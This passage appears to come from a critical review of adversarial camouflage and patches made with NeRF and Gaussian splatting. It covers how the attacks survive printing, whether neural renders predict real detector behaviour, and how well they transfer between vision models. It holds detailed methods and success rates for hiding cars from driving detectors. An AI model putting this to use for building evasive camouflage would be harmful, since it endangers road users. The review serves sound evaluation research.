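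A splat model has a similar problem. The splats overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and nothing in the file marks which of them form the outside of the car or distinguishes a splat on the door from a stray one floating beside it.

### From density to a coat of colour

The conversion usually has four steps.

| Step | What survives | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Extract a surface | The overall shape | Semi-transparent matter, thin parts, colours in front of or behind the surface |
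| Unwrap it into a flat image | The colour of each point | Continuity of the pattern across cuts |
| Bake one colour per point | Whatever looks the same from every side | View-dependent colour |
| Print it or apply it as a wrap | Colours within the printer's range | Very saturated colours, fine detail, the match between stored and real light |

The usual way to extract a surface from a radiance field is marching cubes, which places triangles where the density crosses a chosen threshold. For splats, Lou and colleagues use SuGaR in both PGA and R-PGA. After training, SuGaR finds points where the splats' combined density crosses a chosen level and fits a mesh to those points. GS2Mesh (Wolf, Bracha and Kimmel, 2024) uses rendered images instead of the splats' positions. It renders pairs of slightly shifted views, estimates depth from each pair with a stereo-matching network, and merges the depths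 into one mesh.

An ordinary mesh surface is opaque, so semi-transparent parts of the model must either become solid or disappear. A density threshold removes a faint stray splat, along with any colour the attack gave it, but can turn a dense one into a bump on the car door or a separate lump in the air. A car window, which a splat model may represent as a thin haze with the seats showing through, can become a solid panel or a hole.

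Unwrapping cuts the mesh into patches and lays them flat, so every point on the object has a place in an ordinary image. Flattening a curved patch distorts it, as a flat map distorts the globe. This does little harm in a colour 3D print, because the distortion cancels out when the image goes back onto the same surface. It causes more problems for a wrap, because the printed film has to stretch over a curved bonnet and be split at the gaps between panels.

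Baking then chooses a single colour for each point. If a point has brightness $c(v)$ from direction $v$, the single value that fits all views best, in terms of squared error, is the average, and the error that remains is the variance between views:

$$c^{*}=\mathbb{E}_v[c(v)],\qquad \mathbb{E}_v\big[(c(v)-c^{*})^2\big]=\mathrm{Var}_v[c(v)].$$

A bonnet in a CLOAK-style attack might have a red value of 0.8 from the side and 0.3 from above. If three quarters of the views are from the side, baking averages these to 0.675 everywhere. The real bonnet would be the same duller red from every direction and would no longer look like asphalt from above.

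PGA changes only the zero-order coefficient $k_0$, so the attack does not alter the variance of color across viewing directions. Baking therefore keeps all of the attack's change and discards only the highlights that the reconstruction already had, provided that no splats float in front of the surface.

Baking can lose more of 3DGAA's result, because even its appearance-only mode changes opacity. When a splat becomes more transparent, its colour mixes with whatever is behind it, and the mixture differs for each camera. Baking has to replace these mixtures with one colour.

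### Light that falls on the object twice

Baking can also include the original lighting in the new paint's colours. If a grey car receives 1.6 units of light on its sunny side and 0.4 on its shaded side, ordinary splats might store brightnesses of 0.8 and 0.2.

If someone prints these values as paint and parks the car in the same place, the light acts on them a second time. The sunny side has a brightness of 1.28, which a camera would clip to white, and the shaded side has a brightness of 0.08. The contrast has grown from 4:1 to 16:1. If the car then turns around, both sides have the same brightness, 0.32.

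R-PGA avoids much of this problem, to the extent that its reconstruction separates paint from light correctly. Taking the photographs under a cloudy sky would also reduce the error, because diffuse light produces less shading.

### TT3D in three renderers and in print

TT3D has the most fully documented conversion. This attack adjusts the weights of a radiance field to colour a mesh. Huang and colleagues extract the mesh before the attack starts, so any flaw in the extraction affects the object's shape but can't damage the adversarial pattern, which the optimisation fits to the finished mesh. After the attack, they unwrap the mesh and bake the radiance field's colours into a texture image.

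They tested 100 digital objects in Nvdiffrast, the renderer used during the attack, and in Blender and MeshLab, two 3D programs that the attack had not used. They also printed 20 objects in colour, ten optimised against ResNet-101 and ten against DenseNet-121. They placed each printed object on three backgrounds and filmed it through a full circle with a smartphone, taking about 200 frames each time.

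The table shows the share of images that received the target label. "Others" is the average over the ten classifiers that the attack did not use. The printed results are averages over the three backgrounds.

| Where the classifier saw the object | ResNet-101 (surrogate) | Others | DenseNet-121 (surrogate) | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvdiffrast | 89.0% | 65.4% | 96.7% | 51.1% |
| Blender | 83.9% | 47.9% | 88.8% | 35.3% |
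| MeshLab | 60.7% | 48.7% | 74.7% | 39.2% |
| Printed object | 83.1% | 51.6% | 82.4% | 38.1% |

Huang and colleagues say that changing the renderer caused "no significant performance degradation". That is hard to accept for MeshLab, where success against ResNet-101, the surrogate, fell by 28 percentage points. In Blender, success against ResNet-101 fell by only 5 points, but that figure is misleadingly good, because success against the other classifiers fell by more than 17 points, over a quarter of its original level.

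Shading is a likely cause. The renderer used during the attack draws the vertex colours without modelling light separately, whereas Blender and MeshLab can add their own lighting. The paper's example pictures differ between the three renderers, but Huang and colleagues did not vary the lighting and the other settings separately to find out which mattered.

The printed objects succeeded against their own surrogates 76% to 92% of the time, depending on the background. Their success rates against other classifiers varied much more, from 21% to 90%. On average, the prints did about as well against those classifiers as the digital objects did in Blender and MeshLab. Most of the loss may therefore come from leaving the original renderer, with printing adding little.

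The sample is too small to be confident of this. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 20 objects they printed, and the digital averages come from all 100. If the printed objects were unusually effective ones, printing lowers the success rate by more than the table shows. Each printed result also comes from only ten objects, so a single object that never worked would lower its group's success rate by ten points. The 2,000 frames behind each figure contain far less information than 2,000 separate trials would, because neighbouring frames of a film are nearly identical.

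The background also had a large effect. ResNet-50 gave the target label to the objects optimised on ResNet-101 in 46% and 42% of frames on two backgrounds, but in 85% on the third. All three were new to the attack, which had used only a plain white background. The objects worked on all of them, which is encouraging for the method, but the result on any one background would have been a poor guide to the others.

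An unaltered print would matter less as a control here than in a detection test, because TT3D counts only one randomly chosen wrong label as a success. A classifier would rarely label an unaltered loaf of bread a stove.

### Keeping the car's own shape

A texture attack on a car avoids most of the losses in the conversion because the real car already has a surface. The extracted mesh only needs to be accurate enough to show where each colour goes. If it puts the door 5 millimetres too far out, the pattern might be a few millimetres out of place, which hardly matters when its patches are tens of centimetres wide. The attacker also doesn't have to manufacture the stray splats or replace the car's glass windows.

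An attack on the splats' positions and sizes can be lost when a surface is extracted, because extraction tends to smooth away the small gaps and overlaps the attack may depend on. The shape changes in TT3D survive because a 3D printer can reproduce the altered mesh.

R-PGA marks the area for the camouflage on the real object with stickers in a distinctive colour, such as red, before the photographs are taken. A segmentation network then finds the stickers in each photograph, and their outline becomes the mask for the attack. The digital pattern should therefore fit the area available on the car.

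Fixing the shape weakens the attack, though not by much in 3DGAA's digital tests. When Zhang and colleagues let the attack change only appearance, mAP fell to 13.6%, compared with 7.4% for the full attack. Changing appearance alone achieved about 92% of the full drop, but took 75 seconds of optimisation instead of 10. This attack could still change opacity as well as colour, so changing only colour might work somewhat less well.

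A finished pattern is also specific to one vehicle, because its colours are attached to that vehicle's splats. Zhang and colleagues suggest adapting it to another vehicle by matching the texture image to the new surface and running a few more optimisation steps. Another option is to start a new attack from the old result.

### Physical tests of the vehicle attacks

The physical evidence for the four vehicle attacks is uneven. The table shows the real-world examples in PGA's supplement and the physical tests of the other three.

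| Attack | Scale | Objects | Conditions | Victims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGA | Full-size | One car, one T-shirt | Several viewpoints | Not named | Pictures only, no scores |
| R-PGA | Miniature (1:24) | One toy car with printed stickers | Three light levels, all directions, two camera angles | YOLOv3 | AP@0.5 fell from 91.3% to 28.4% |
| 3DGAA | Miniature | One car body with printed wraps | Indoors and outdoors, by day and by night | YOLOv5, SSD, Faster R-CNN, Mask R-CNN | AP@0.5 fell from 84–96% to 18–36% |
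| Adv3D | — | Shown in a video | — | — | No measurements in the paper |

The Adv3D in the table is the attack by Li and colleagues, whose only physical evidence is the video.

Lou and colleagues state that PGA outperforms earlier methods in physical tests as well as digital ones. In the supplement, they start from photographs of a real car and a real person and show detections with and without the adversarial pattern. It isn't clear whether they made the patterned T-shirt and car camouflage or only rendered them.

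To test R-PGA, Lou and colleagues took about 1,200 photographs of a toy car for each camouflage, at distances of 20 to 50 centimetres. YOLOv3 was both the surrogate model and the only detector attacked, so this white-box test provides no evidence of physical transfer to another detector.

| Camouflage on the toy car | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 91.3% |
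| DTA | 78.7% | 80.4% | 90.7% | 83.3% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 36.1% | 22.1% | 45.3% | 34.5% |
| ACTIVE | 34.7% | 24.3% | 39.6% | 32.8% |
| R-PGA | 30.3% | 18.5% | 36.4% | 28.4% |

There is no toy car with a random pattern for comparison, but DTA's result partly makes up for this. DTA's camouflage also covers the car in unusual colours, and YOLOv3's score fell by only 8 points, so unusual colours alone probably don't explain R-PGA's much larger effect.

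In Lou and colleagues' table, R-PGA beat the best earlier method, ACTIVE, by 4.4 points. They report a lead of 6.1 points because they name RAUCA-E2E, a later version of RAUCA, as the best earlier method. The comparison leaves out PGA, so we can't tell from it whether separating paint from light helped on a real object. R-PGA's score in low light was about twice its score in normal light, even though the method was designed to cope with changes in lighting.

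Compared with an unpainted car, R-PGA lowered YOLOv3's score by 96% in the CARLA simulator and by 69% on the toy car. The CARLA test images show a vehicle with the camouflage applied, which suggests that the pattern had already been through extraction and baking. If so, those steps weakened the attack only a little, and most of the drop between the simulator and the toy car came from the printing, the real light, the camera and the toy.

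Zhang and colleagues tested only the appearance-only version of 3DGAA. They put every texture on the same rigid miniature body, so differences in the results can't come from shape. They also included a random texture, which makes this the best-controlled of the vehicle tests.

| Texture on the miniature | YOLOv5 | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 84.2% | 96.3% | 94.6% |
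| Random | 80.0% | 76.3% | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| FCA (mesh-based) | 60.8% | 48.3% | 62.9% | 67.9% |
| 3DGAA, appearance only | 32.1% | 17.9% | 35.8% | 34.6% |

The random texture lowered the average score by 11 points, and 3DGAA's lowered it by 62, so about a sixth of 3DGAA's drop might come from the car simply looking strange. The remaining effect is large on all four detectors.

Zhang and colleagues label these scores AP@0.5, but all 24 scores in their table, including those for two other earlier attacks, match multiples of 1/240 after rounding. That would be very unlikely for average precision, and it suggests that each score is the share of 240 photographs in which the detector found the car, perhaps 60 for each lighting condition. This would still be a sensible measure, but it would ignore false boxes and wouldn't be directly comparable with R-PGA's AP.

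The 3DGAA paper also tested a printed texture optimised without the method's augmentation module. It reports that this texture reduced the detectors' confidence only mildly and was sensitive to the light, while the texture optimised with the module worked in all four settings. The paper supports this comparison only with example pictures, as its table of scores includes just one version of 3DGAA.

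The scored tests in R-PGA and 3DGAA both use miniature cars, which are a reasonable way to test whether printed colours still work in front of a camera but are less informative about traffic. R-PGA's photographs correspond to distances of 4.8 to 12 metres from a full-size car, but the camera looked down at angles of 30 and 60 degrees. Even the lowest position would be about 2.4 metres above the middle of the car, which is more like the view from a drone or roadside pole than from another car.

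Zhang and colleagues say that their procedure extends to full-size vehicles if the wrap and the viewing distance grow in proportion, but they did not test this. Scaling both would keep the car the same size in the image, but other conditions would change. A lamp half a metre from a toy car lights the near end much more strongly than the far end, whereas the sun lights both equally. A full-size car also has real glass, gaps between its panels and dirt on its paint, and its background would be a street.

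## Do neural renders predict what a camera and a detector will see?

Researchers who build adversarial objects with NeRF or 3DGS often justify the choice by calling the images realistic. "Realistic" can mean that a render looks like a photograph to people, that a vision model responds to it as it would to a photograph of the same scene, or that an adversarial pattern succeeds in the render as often as it does on the real object.

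Evidence for one of these claims only weakly supports the others. People may not notice a slight blur on a distant van, but a detector may miss the van because of it. A detector may also find every ordinary car in a set of renders even though the renderer smooths away the fine pattern an attack depends on.

### What people think of the images

People seem to prefer splat renders to mesh renders. *Habitat-GS* (2026), a paper on a navigation simulator that uses 3DGS, had people rank images of both kinds. They ranked the splat render higher in 61.9% of the pairwise comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The paper also ran 240 renders of each kind and 480 real photographs through CLIP and DINOv2, two networks that summarise an image as a list of numbers. The splat renders were closer to the photographs on every measure. For example, the CLIP distance to the paper's own photographs was 0.155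 for splats and 0.256 for meshes.

These distances compare whole sets of images, so they can't show whether a detector would recognise a particular car in a particular render. A render can also look good when its geometry is wrong. *3DROID* (Cho, Lee and Kwak, 2026) reconstructed robot workspaces as splats from four camera views. It then compared the rendered depth of the robot's surface with the depth calculated from the robot's joint positions. Even with the best camera data, the median error was 7 to 8 centimetres.

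### Detectors on matched photographs and renders

Testing the second claim requires a photograph and a render from the same camera position. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, made such pairs from 111 nuScenes scenes. They fitted NeuRAD, then the leading neural renderer for driving data, to most of the images from each drive and rendered the held-out views. These views lie between the training images, so they are the easiest new views to render. They also excluded night scenes and heavy rain, because no neural renderer for driving data could handle lens flare and spray.

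They ran three camera-only detectors, all trained on real images, on both the photographs and the renders. Detection agreement in the table measures how well a detector's boxes in the photographs match its boxes in the renders, whether or not the boxes are correct. It would be 100% if the two sets were identical.

| Detector | mAP, photographs | mAP, renders | Share lost | Detection agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
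| FCOS3D | 0.322 | 0.135 | 58% | 46% |
| PETR | 0.386 | 0.202 | 48% | 55% |
| BEVFormer | 0.384 | 0.291 | 24% | 77% |

FCOS3D lost 58% of its mAP on neural renders of an ordinary street, about as much as the 57% it lost to the adversarial car in Li and colleagues' *Adv3D*. This doesn't undermine the *Adv3D* result, because everything except the car was a photograph. But when the whole scene is a neural render, a low score under attack is little evidence that the attack worked without the score on the same render before the attack.

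The detectors' ranking also changed. PETR and BEVFormer are almost equal on photographs, but PETR is nine points worse on renders. Someone who compared them only in a neural simulator would conclude that BEVFormer is much better. The same problem could affect comparisons of how well an attack transfers, because a victim model that already performs poorly on renders may look especially vulnerable.

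Lindström and colleagues narrowed the gap by training a network to add NeRF-like flaws to ordinary photographs, then fine-tuning the detectors on the results. FCOS3D's mAP on renders rose from 0.135 to 0.245, with no loss on real images. PETR's rose from 0.202 to 0.261 on renders but fell from 0.386 to 0.314 on real images. This is a reasonable way to make a simulator more useful to developers who can retrain their detector. It is less useful for predicting an attack on someone else's detector, because the fine-tuned model is not the one being attacked.

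### Leaving the recorded path

A closed-loop test moves the camera to places where the recording car never drove, which exposes depth errors that were invisible from the original path. Suppose a reconstruction places the side of a parked car 11 metres ahead when it is really 10 metres away. From the recorded position, each point can still land on the right pixel. If the camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and moves 2 metres sideways, each point should shift by 200 pixels but shifts by only 182. The car is then 18 pixels out of place, and parts with different depth errors no longer line up.

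Lindström and colleagues shifted the camera by 1 and 2 metres in a smaller set of scenes and moved the correct boxes to match. They used the fine-tuned detectors, so the losses would probably be larger without fine-tuning. FID in the table measures the distance between the features of a set of renders and those of a set of photographs, with lower values being better. It doesn't need a photograph from each new position.

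| Images | FID | FCOS3D mAP | PETR mAP | BEVFormer mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | – | 0.309 | 0.355 | 0.356 |
| Renders, recorded path | 52.0 | 0.233 | 0.275 | 0.323 |
| Renders, 1 metre to the side | 77.0 | 0.199 | 0.254 | 0.296 |
| Renders, 2 metres to the side | 95.7 | 0.165 | 0.222 | 0.269 |

The detectors lost 9% to 25% of the mAP they achieved on photographs when the view was rendered from the recorded path, and 24% to 47% when it was rendered from 2 metres away, which is less than a full lane change.

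Poor rendering may not explain all of the extra loss, because a detector trained on cars that stay in their lane might also do worse on real photographs from the shifted positions. There are no such photographs to test this. Two other results suggest that unfamiliar views matter. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that mAP fell by 19.6% on average, but by only 7.2% for BEVFormer, when detectors were tested with a different camera arrangement from the one they were trained on. Lindström and colleagues also tested MapTRv2, a network that maps lane markings and road edges, on renders turned by 90 degrees. Its mAP was 0.052 after fine-tuning on unrotated renders and 0.173 after fine-tuning that also included rotated ones. The test images were the same both times, so much of the original failure came from the unusual angle.

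*Para-Lane* (2025), a dataset of real drives along neighbouring lanes, provides a way to separate the two causes. A splat scene built from one lane can be compared with photographs from the next. The researchers found that image quality fell to varying degrees when the camera moved sideways, and they recommend reconstructing a scene from several passes. They did not measure detection, but detection agreement needs no labels, so someone could run a detector on these pairs and see how much of the loss remains when both images show the same unfamiliar view.

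Newer renderers have improved, though the problem remains. In *DriveSplat* (2025), a splat method beat its competitors when the camera moved 1 or 2 metres, but at 5 metres all the methods performed about equally, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of showing what the cameras never recorded. *ReconDreamer#* (2026) combines reconstruction with image generation to fill in such views. On Waymo driving data, it lowered its predecessor's FID from 72.0 to 66.4 at 3 metres and from 111.9 to 95.0 at 6 metres. This is encouraging because Lindström and colleagues found that FID tracks BEVFormer's detection agreement well. However, FID values from different datasets aren't comparable, and FID doesn't measure how many cars a detector would still miss.

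### Planners and robots

Some later studies compare the behaviour of a whole driving system on real and simulated input, and report smaller gaps. In *RealEngine* (2025), switching from real to simulated input changed the planning scores of two driving models, both trained only on real data, by about 1%. Both models also use LiDAR, so this is weak evidence about the camera images alone. A planner can also choose the same path after missing a parked car, so its score is a poor test of detection. *SaLF* (2025), which introduces a faster neural renderer, compared both detections and plans on 187 highway sequences. For both, the gap between real and simulated data was smaller than with UniSim, an earlier neural simulator.

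Robot experiments show more clearly which conclusions carry over to reality. In *GSWorld*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) combined splat scenes with a physics simulator and tested two robot control policies trained only on real data. Averaged over four tasks, the first policy succeeded 41.0% of the time in simulation and 50.0% in reality, and the second 43.5% and 55.0%. Success was lower in simulation for all eight combinations of policy and task, but the policy that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot. Such a simulation would be good enough for choosing between policies, but not for predicting a failure rate. The real-world figures come from only ten trials per task, with half marks for partial success, and errors in the simulated physics may account for some of the gap between simulation and reality.

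Rendering can also change the outcome of a drive without any attack. *RECAST* (2026) ran the planner GTRS-Dense through the same 54 simulated drives several times, changing only how the simulator rendered the other vehicle, and the planner's closed-loop results changed. The unaltered car used as a control for an adversarial one therefore has to come from the same renderer.

### Embedding a printed patch in a splat scene

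Few studies test the third claim by comparing the same attack in a render and in reality from matched camera positions. The most direct test is in *AdvScene*, where Yuan and Zhang compare real and rendered patches.

They first photograph an object without a patch and fit a splat scene to the images. They then choose one view, the anchor view, and optimise a flat patch for it with an ordinary image-based attack, which produces a single picture of the patched object. The difficult step is adding the patch to the 3D scene so that it also looks right from other views.

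The existing splats are correctly placed on the object's surface, but they are often too large or too sparse to show the patch's fine detail. New, smaller splats could show it, but with only one picture to match, the optimisation might leave them floating in front of the object. Yuan and Zhang therefore use both. They change only the colour and opacity of the existing splats, while the new ones can also move and change size.

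Two losses control the anchor view:

$$L_{\text{patch}}=\frac{\sum_p M(p)\,\lVert I(p)-I^{\star}(p)\rVert_1}{\sum_p M(p)},\qquad L_{\text{keep}}=\frac{\sum_p (1-M(p))\,\lVert I(p)-I^{0}(p)\rVert_1}{\sum_p (1-M(p))}.$$

Here $I$ is the current render, $I^{\star}$ is the picture with the patch, $I^0$ is the render of the clean scene, and the mask $M$ equals 1 at the pixels $p$ that the patch covers. The first loss makes the patch area match the picture, and the second keeps the rest of the image the same as in the clean render.

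Other views have no picture of the patch to match, so the method computes where the patch's splats should appear in each view and penalises any change in colour or stray opacity outside that area. It also fits a plane to the front of the object, places the new splats on it and limits how far each one can move. An extra penalty on movement in front of or behind the surface is meant to prevent the floating layers that PGA also had to suppress.

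### Seven objects, photographed and rendered

Yuan and Zhang tested the method on three road signs and on a laptop, binder, book and envelope, with about 305 images per scene. They photographed each object with its printed patch, estimated the camera position for every photograph and rendered the splat scene from the same position. A vision transformer (ViT) image classifier then labelled both images. The attack counted as successful if the classifier gave the patch's target label.

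For comparison, they also pasted the warped flat patch onto a render of the clean scene as an overlay.

| Distance | Angle | Real patch | Splat scene | Overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
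| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

At distances up to 3 metres, the splat scene predicted the real success rate to within about 5 percentage points in every row. This is good evidence that a splat scene can predict how a flat patch behaves at close range. Pixel values in the clean renders differed from those in the photographs by an average of 0.137, or about 14% of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1. A render apparently doesn't have to match a photograph closely to predict an attack's success rate.

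Beyond 3 metres, the patch succeeded 42% of the time in the splat scene, but the real patch succeeded only 25% of the time. The overlay gave rates that were too low, but closer to the real ones in both distant rows. Yuan and Zhang suggest that errors in the reconstruction and camera position matter more when the object covers fewer pixels. Camera noise and blur could also erase a small pattern that stays clear in the render. Yuan and Zhang therefore restrict their main conclusions to near and medium distances, which are short for driving, since a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 3 metres in about a fifth of a second.

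At angles over 45 degrees, the real patch almost never worked from less than a metre away but worked 67% of the time from 1 to 3 metres, which angle alone can't explain. Different objects may dominate the two distance ranges, since there are only seven objects and some patches may be much stronger than others. If so, the overlay's worst failure may depend on a few objects, even though a rate of 0.19% implies at least 500 photographs.

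### What the 99.3% score measures

Yuan and Zhang summarise the match between renders and photographs with a consistency score:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\big|\text{ASR}_{\text{render}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{photo}}\big|.$$

The splat scene scores 99.30% over all the images and the overlay 93.54%. These figures compare average success rates, not individual pairs of images. If the attack succeeded in a random 45.96% of the renders, regardless of whether it succeeded in the matching photographs, the score would still be 99.30%, but the render and the photograph would agree in only about half of the pairs.

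Errors in opposite directions also cancel in the overall average. The overlay scores 93.54% despite being wrong by 60 points in one row. With the eight rows weighted equally, the typical error is 6 points for the splat scene and 19 for the overlay. These errors describe both methods better than the overall scores.

The separate rows narrow the range of possible agreement between renders and photographs, but mostly leave it wide. For close views within 15 degrees, success rates of 62.57% and 58.55% are compatible with the two outcomes agreeing on anywhere from 21% to 96% of pairs. Only in the close, oblique row must they agree on nearly all pairs, because the attack never succeeded in the renders and almost never in the photographs. The experiment already has matched pairs, so the researchers could report how often the two outcomes agree.

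The same classifier was both the surrogate and the victim, so the experiment doesn't test whether the renders also predict transfer to another model. A small rendering error may matter more for transferred attacks, because they often succeed by a narrower margin.

The experiment also doesn't compare neural renderers with mesh renderers. Both methods use a splat background and differ only in how they add the patch. A mesh rectangle textured with the patch would have been an informative third method. From 75 degrees off its axis, it would appear at about a quarter of its full width, as a real patch does, so it might avoid the overlay's worst error without any splats. For driving, *Cam2Sim* (2026) provides a tool for a related comparison, which can send a steering network either the CARLA simulator's ordinary images or splat renders of the same recorded drive.

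### The operational envelope

Yuan and Zhang argue that a single success rate is the wrong way to describe a patch. They propose measuring its operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which it works:

$$\mathcal{E}=\{\theta\in\Theta : S(\theta)=1\}.$$

Each condition $\theta$ combines the camera's position relative to the object, its direction and zoom, and where the object appears in the image. $S(\theta)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A patch that works only from one carefully chosen position has a tiny envelope and poses little practical risk.

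They estimated envelopes in 59 reconstructed scenes of everyday objects from the CO3D dataset and 28 Waymo driving scenes with traffic signs. For each scene, they varied nine quantities one at a time, rendering three slightly different views at each of 91 values, which gave 2,457 views per scene. Success was usually highest near the anchor view and fell as the camera moved away. Rolling the camera mattered least, because it barely changes the visible shape of the patch. In the driving scenes the envelopes were lopsided, since a car passes a roadside sign on one side only.

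Changing one quantity at a time samples the envelope along only nine lines, so it can miss combinations such as close, oblique views, where the overlay failed in the physical test. The driving results also go beyond that test because they concern two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, rather than a classifier, and because cars usually film road signs from more than 3 metres away.

The researchers also used the envelopes to compare ways of making a patch. Without expectation over transformation, patches hardly worked away from the anchor view. Training with random changes of perspective, rotation and size restored most of the effect, while training only with blur, noise and compression restored almost none. Penalties for unprintable colours made little difference. The result for geometry is convincing because the renders reproduce changes of viewpoint. The results for image degradation and unprintable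 colours are harder to interpret, because the simulation leaves out motion blur and the printer and so could not show the benefit of either measure.

Changes in lighting are also missing, though Lou and colleagues' relightable splats could add them. The car in *Adv3D* doesn't even match the lighting of its background.

These results also don't extend directly to attacks such as PGA and 3DGAA. Yuan and Zhang study flat patches and explicitly leave out 3D objects. Their patches also come from an ordinary image-based attack, so the optimisation never used the splat renderer. PGA and 3DGAA send gradients through the renderer, so the optimisation can find patterns that depend on the renderer's errors, such as semi-transparent layers or misplaced surfaces. The gap between rendered and physical success could be larger for those attacks, even in an equally accurate scene. Measuring it would require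 printing a camouflage optimised through splats and photographing it from the same positions as the renders.

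## Do these attacks transfer better than those made with mesh renderers?

Researchers who use NeRF or 3DGS often argue that the renders used in mesh attacks limit how well those attacks work. In the abstract of PGA, for example, Lou and colleagues partly blame the weakness of earlier camouflages on ready-made meshes and simulated surroundings. If they are right, optimising through a more faithful renderer should produce a pattern that works on more models.

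Published comparisons give only weak support to the idea that these attacks transfer better than those made with mesh renderers. TT3D reports the largest gain, but it uses a mesh renderer to produce its images, and the best mesh camouflage transfers at least as well as PGA. R-PGA beats every mesh method in its comparison, but it also differs from them in ways that have little to do with Gaussian splatting.

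### TT3D against vertex colours

TT3D colours a mesh by adjusting the weights of a radiance field. Huang and colleagues compare it with an adapted version of the 2019 attack MeshAdv, which changes vertex colours and positions directly. The table gives the share of renders that received the target label. A classifier choosing at random among ImageNet's thousand labels would give the target label to 0.1% of renders.

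| Surrogate | Attack | Success on surrogate | Average of ten victims | Range over victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Vertex colours | 99.9% | 3.3% | 0.8% to 8.7% |
| ResNet-101 | TT3D | 89.0% | 65.4% | 51.5% to 89.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | Vertex colours | 99.1% | 2.2% | 1.1% to 3.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | TT3D | 96.7% | 51.1% | 36.5% to 71.0% |

The vertex-colour attack barely transfers, even to models similar to the surrogate. ResNet-152, which has the same design as ResNet-101 but more layers, gave the target label in only 8.7% of renders. TT3D's objects did better on Swin-B, a transformer (69.8%), than on VGG-19, an older convolutional network (51.5%).

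TT3D transfers better than the vertex-colour attack even though it changes the objects less. The LPIPS distance between its objects and the originals is 0.115, or 0.145 with the weakest penalty, compared with 0.191 for the other attack.

But both attacks use a mesh renderer, so the advantage can't come from rendering a radiance field either. They differ in how they store colours and in their penalties. The paper doesn't state which random poses and image changes the baseline used.

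The baseline is also easy to beat. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that FCA, DTA and ACTIVE, which optimise a texture image instead of separate vertex colours, transfer to some extent. They leave these methods out because the transfer results for them concern untargeted attacks on detectors. A version of ACTIVE adapted to targeted attacks on classifiers would have been a much more informative comparison.

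### Adv3D's transfer between detectors

Li and colleagues optimised a car on each of five detectors and tested every car on all five. Each row of the table is the detector a car was optimised on, and each column is the detector it was tested on. The scores are mAP.

| Car optimised on | FCOS3D | PGD-Det | DETR3D | BEVDet | BEVFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No car | 0.298 | 0.317 | 0.347 | 0.307 | 0.252 |
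| FCOS3D | 0.124 | 0.172 | 0.188 | 0.148 | 0.175 |
| PGD-Det | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.170 | 0.145 | 0.155 |
| DETR3D | 0.144 | 0.150 | 0.133 | 0.140 | 0.136 |
| BEVDet | 0.176 | 0.186 | 0.212 | 0.132 | 0.177 |
| BEVFormer | 0.158 | 0.172 | 0.198 | 0.140 | 0.124 |

For each detector, the four cars optimised on other detectors caused on average 71% to 94% of the drop that its own car caused. Part of every drop comes from the car covering other objects, so these percentages don't measure only the transfer of the adversarial colours. In the one control, an ordinary car lowered BEVDet's mAP to 0.234. The transferred cars lowered it to between 0.140 and 0.148, so the adversarial colours clearly transfer to BEVDet.

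The result for BEVFormer is less clear. If an ordinary car lowered BEVFormer's score by the same 24%, the score would be 0.192. The cars optimised on FCOS3D and BEVDet lowered it only a little further, to 0.175 and 0.177. The car optimised on DETR3D lowered it to 0.136, so its colours probably did transfer.

DETR3D scores high under transferred attack, but its clean score is also high. The transferred cars lowered its score by an average of 45%, about the same as for PGD-Det (46%) and FCOS3D (48%), and more than for BEVFormer (36%). The car made to attack DETR3D lowered its score by 62%, the largest loss in the table. These losses don't support Li and colleagues' suggestion that DETR3D resists the attack better than the others because it reads image features at only a few points.

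None of this compares NeRF with a mesh. Li and colleagues compare Adv3D with earlier mesh attacks only in a list of features, such as whether an attack works in new scenes or needs labelled data. They claim in the abstract of the paper's second version that Adv3D surpasses a mesh baseline, but that version's main text and tables don't include one.

*SABER* directly compares its mesh cylinders with Adv3D's car, and the cylinders hid more vehicles from BEVDet at every distance. This is weak evidence in favour of meshes, because the comparison comes from the paper that proposes the mesh attack and the cylinders stand close to the vehicles they hide. It also measures the strength of the attack on one detector rather than its transfer.

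### Splat camouflages against mesh camouflages

The most useful comparison is in R-PGA. Lou and colleagues took camouflages optimised on YOLOv3 and applied each one to a car in the CARLA simulator. They took 4,320 simulator images per method, covering six kinds of weather, four distances from 5 to 20 metres, ten camera angles from level to directly overhead, and 18 directions around the car. Every method is therefore scored on images from CARLA, so the splat methods are not scored on their own renders.

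The table gives AP@0.5 in per cent, so lower scores mean stronger attacks. The last column is the average of the five victims' scores, recalculated because several averages printed in the paper don't match their rows.

| Camouflage | Type | YOLOv3 (surrogate) | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | Deformable DETR | PVT | Victim average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 52.5 | 74.0 | 57.1 | 62.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 65.1 |
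| FCA | Mesh | 49.8 | 65.5 | 35.1 | 40.4 | 40.7 | 68.8 | 50.1 |
| DTA | Mesh | 34.6 | 40.7 | 22.9 | 31.4 | 29.2 | 56.0 | 36.1 |
| ACTIVE | Mesh | 19.3 | 37.5 | 14.6 | 18.4 | 21.8 | 41.6 | 26.8 |
| RAUCA | Mesh | 18.7 | 36.4 | 14.7 | 17.3 | 10.6 | 50.8 | 26.0 |
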